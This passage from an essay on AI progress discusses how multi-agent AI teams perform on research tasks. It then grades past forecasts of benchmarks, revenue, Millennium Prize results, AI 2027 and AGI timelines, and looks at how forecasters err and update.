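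Agents can do better still if they share what they find as they work. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a theoretical physics study, agents searched for ways to make an exotic electronic state more robust. Teams outperformed isolated agents that had the same instructions, quota and tools, because they searched more widely, combined ideas and built on one another's findings. On a scale where 1 means no strong finding, a team of 5 reached 7.06 and a team of 18 reached 10.56. Agents in the larger team each ran far fewer evaluations (a median of 69, against 235) and finished in about two hours instead of eight. Another run with 18 agents reached only 4.39, so results depend heavily on luck or small changes in the set-up.

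The evidence also favours teams for gathering and combining large amounts of information. In the financial analysis, for example, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63% on the same budget. The team was still far from a super-agent, since it failed more than a third of the time on an entry-level analyst's tasks. A team of much better agents, arranged the same way, could be one if the work is too big for any single agent to take in.

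When tasks required long chains of dependent decisions, however, adding agents made measured planning performance worse. Copies of an agent can't shorten a chain in which every step needs the previous step's result. One faster or more capable agent would help more than more copies.

Work that depends on judgement is hard for teams because they have to choose among their own ideas. In the *TASTE* test, the best model picked the stronger of two research proposals 60% of the time, compared with 77% for human researchers. Suppose a team writes 1,024 proposals and chooses one through a knockout contest. The best proposal has to win ten rounds, which would happen 0.6% of the time (0.6¹⁰) with a judge as accurate as the model and 7% of the time with one as accurate as the human researchers. A thousand agents can easily produce an excellent idea and then discard it, so improving the judge helps more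 on such work than adding agents.

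## How past forecasts have fared

Most forecasts of human-level AI rely partly on judgement, so it helps to know whose has been accurate. In October 2026, Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Many came from the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, which he had joined in August 2025, so he could compare his own accuracy with that of experts, superforecasters and the public.

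Nearly everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts came closer. Only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, and not by much. Todd thinks that anyone who assumed they meant six to 18 months when they said "six months" would have done pretty well.

### Benchmarks and revenue

Forecasts for some benchmarks were far too low. Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most of the panel expected. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies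 passed that by July.

For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within his stated range. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the fast trend and the old one, and the fast trend continued. He says he also misjudged how scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated the rise from 2% to 4% as if it were a rise from 10% to 12%.

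Todd chose which forecasts to assess, and he mostly reports whose were too slow or too fast without formally measuring accuracy. His test is also easy for company leaders to pass, because their predictions are often vague and he allows them up to three times as long as they predicted.

A different group predicted benchmark results much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes 421 people, most fairly new to AI, who made forecasts around the start of 2025 for the end of that year.

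| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
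| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The 421 survey respondents almost exactly predicted the FrontierMath score for the end of 2025. Months later, with more evidence, Todd and most of the panel expected a lower score for the end of 2026. Half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were probably readier to believe in a steep trend. But even they underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure.

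### What the panel expected

In August and September 2025, the panel considered whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem (LEAP, 2025). The median expert gave this a 20% chance by 2030 (Bazir, *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*) and a 60% chance by 2040 (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem a year later. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November 2026, and on the same day Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes, as Williams reports.

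The 60% forecast wasn't bad. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The experts' 60% scores

(1 − 0.6)² = 0.16,

while their 20% by 2030 scores 0.64, far worse than a coin toss. They thought AI would probably do this eventually but badly misjudged how soon. If their 20% was spread evenly over the years to the end of 2030, they gave only about a 5% chance to the 14 months in which it happened.

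Other forecasters weren't much closer. In November 2025, Metaculus users answering isinlor's question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI* (2020) put the chance at 38%. Todd himself had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of this kind by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted it. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

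The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon began to look too low even sooner. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

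The experts' short-term forecast, a rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, implies one doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original long-run trend, so the forecast was reasonable, though slightly out of date. Their longer forecast is harder to defend. They gave even odds that AI would reach eight hours by 2030, which requires only 2.4 doublings from 1.5 hours, or one every 18 to 23 months, depending on whether they meant the start or the end of 2030. The median expert apparently expected growth to slow to less than half its historical rate almost immediately. The superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037.

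The same panel gives 2050 for AGI, and these misses are a reason to suspect that this date is also too late. They don't show by how much, since a panellist could misjudge software tasks and still be right about how hard it is to automate every office job.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to grade because it contains many dates and numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That estimate gives every category equal weight. Giving every prediction equal weight instead produces a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. In August, Lifland and colleagues used later data to raise the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

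In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, starting in January, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this period would start in December 2027. At 90%, it would start in March 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo warned in February that growth in computing power and staff would probably slow, which would delay the start to mid-2028 or later.

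AI companies' revenue was higher than the scenario predicted. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, against the $38 billion predicted for the leading company. Agents did worse than predicted at software repair. The scenario had them scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score Lifland and Kokotajlo counted was 74.5%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The 0.66 figure is the fairer measure of the forecast because readers in 2025 saw the published curve.

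Outside graders disagreed even about what had happened. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a forum post from October, found that the predictions for August had come true in September. It reported that Claude Opus 4.1 scored 80% on SWE-bench Verified in August, while Lifland and Kokotajlo put the same model at 74.5%. Some of the post's scores came from running many attempts in parallel and choosing one, and readers argued about whether that should count. One reader pointed out that a month's delay on a forecast made four or five months earlier is a 20 to 25% slowdown. Another looked only at recent progress and estimated that it was over 60% slower than forecast.

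The most important measure in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, which nobody can observe directly. The newsletter Second Thoughts wrote in spring 2026 that this uplift had reached only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mostly because, since writing the scenario, they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in April 2025. They thought the uplift had grown at about the expected rate since then. By November they said that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. Although most of that change came from new evidence about Anthropic, a measure that can shift so much within a year is a poor basis for judging forecasts.

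A scenario of this kind should predict events somewhat too early even if its writers understand the technology perfectly. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that every step can run much later than expected but only a little earlier, so the delays add up. For example, if each of ten consecutive steps most likely takes two months but takes three on average, a scenario that uses the most likely lengths will last 20 months, while the real sequence will take 30 on average. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 at the time of publication already implied that events would move at perhaps three quarters of the scenario's pace, which is close to what happened.

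### Predictions that came too early

Other forecasts were too early. Elon Musk said in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* recalls. That clearly didn't happen, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only Eliezer Yudkowsky's came true. He had bet against Paul Christiano that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed were Elon Musk's prediction, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and one from 2016 by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.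 Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. The number of American radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023.

The ledger shows one success in five, while Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too fast, partly because the two use different scoring. In the ledger, any missed deadline is a failure, whereas Todd measures how late the forecast was. Agents did spread widely through software work in 2026, so Altman was perhaps a year out. Todd's rule is generous to Musk, whose claim would also satisfy it if such AI appeared by the end of 2027, even though that would be three times as long as he allowed. The ledger also consists of the most prominent predictions, and people tend to notice a prediction because it is extreme.

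Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 for AGI by 2027, also gave figures that others could check. Readers of *How did Leo do*, a review of his essays, discussed his revenue forecast as his clearest miss. He had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026, but the best figure that spring was $60 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion by July, though neither had alone.

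The State of AI Report (2026) has a longer record and stricter rules. Its authors set a threshold and a deadline for each prediction, never edit the wording afterwards, and publish a reason for every verdict. Of the ten predictions they made in 2025, they graded 2 as right, 5 as partly right and 3 as wrong. Counting each partly right prediction as half, they scored 45%, compared with 59% for all their earlier predictions. The five "partly right" grades are somewhat suspect because the authors grade their own predictions.

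These forecasters' earlier predictions were most accurate about what companies would do (75%, with half credit for partly correct predictions) and least accurate about geopolitics and investment (38%). Most misses were wrong about timing rather than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer. AGI dates that depend on export controls, war or continued investment therefore rely on the kinds of predictions they have been worst at.

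### From benchmarks to AGI

Benchmark forecasts can be scored within a year or two, but most AGI forecasts take longer. Nobody can yet check whether people who forecast benchmarks accurately also forecast AGI accurately. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. Someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still give a late date for AGI because they think benchmarks reveal little about ordinary work. The same problem affects superforecasters, who earned their reputation on questions about elections and wars. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this skill extends to unusual ones.

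The recent misses also count for less than their number suggests, because they have a common cause. Anyone who doubted that the fast trend since 2024 would continue was too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and the time horizon all at once. If n forecasts have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they contain as much information about a forecaster's average bias as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

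independent forecasts. For ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2. So Todd's results are strong evidence that most people misjudged one trend, and much weaker evidence that they are habitually too cautious.

Older records don't show a constant bias either. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Revenue has since been higher than people expected. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts for 32 milestones from a 2016 survey of AI researchers and found that, on the broadest measure, the researchers had been about right.

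Forecasters on both sides are too sure of themselves. For *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini (2025) asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answer to each question. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them, and he found the same overconfidence on every question. This is a good reason to widen the range around any predicted date for AGI, including early dates.

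People may also revise their dates more readily in one direction, though the evidence for this is mixed. In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, and in 2026 it moved them earlier. It pointed out in April that it had promised to update both ways. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its question about AI's importance again nine months later, 15% of the experts and superforecasters raised their answer by more than one level and 11% lowered it.

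Evidence for an early date tends to arrive on a particular day, as a proof or a new model, while evidence for a late date is often just another month in which nothing decisive happened. Forecasters should count those months too. If a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 13% chance of arriving each year, the median is five years away. After a year without AGI, if nothing else has changed, the median is still five years away, so the forecast date should be a year later. Someone who moves the date earlier after every striking result but never moves it later in the quiet months will end up with a date that is too early.
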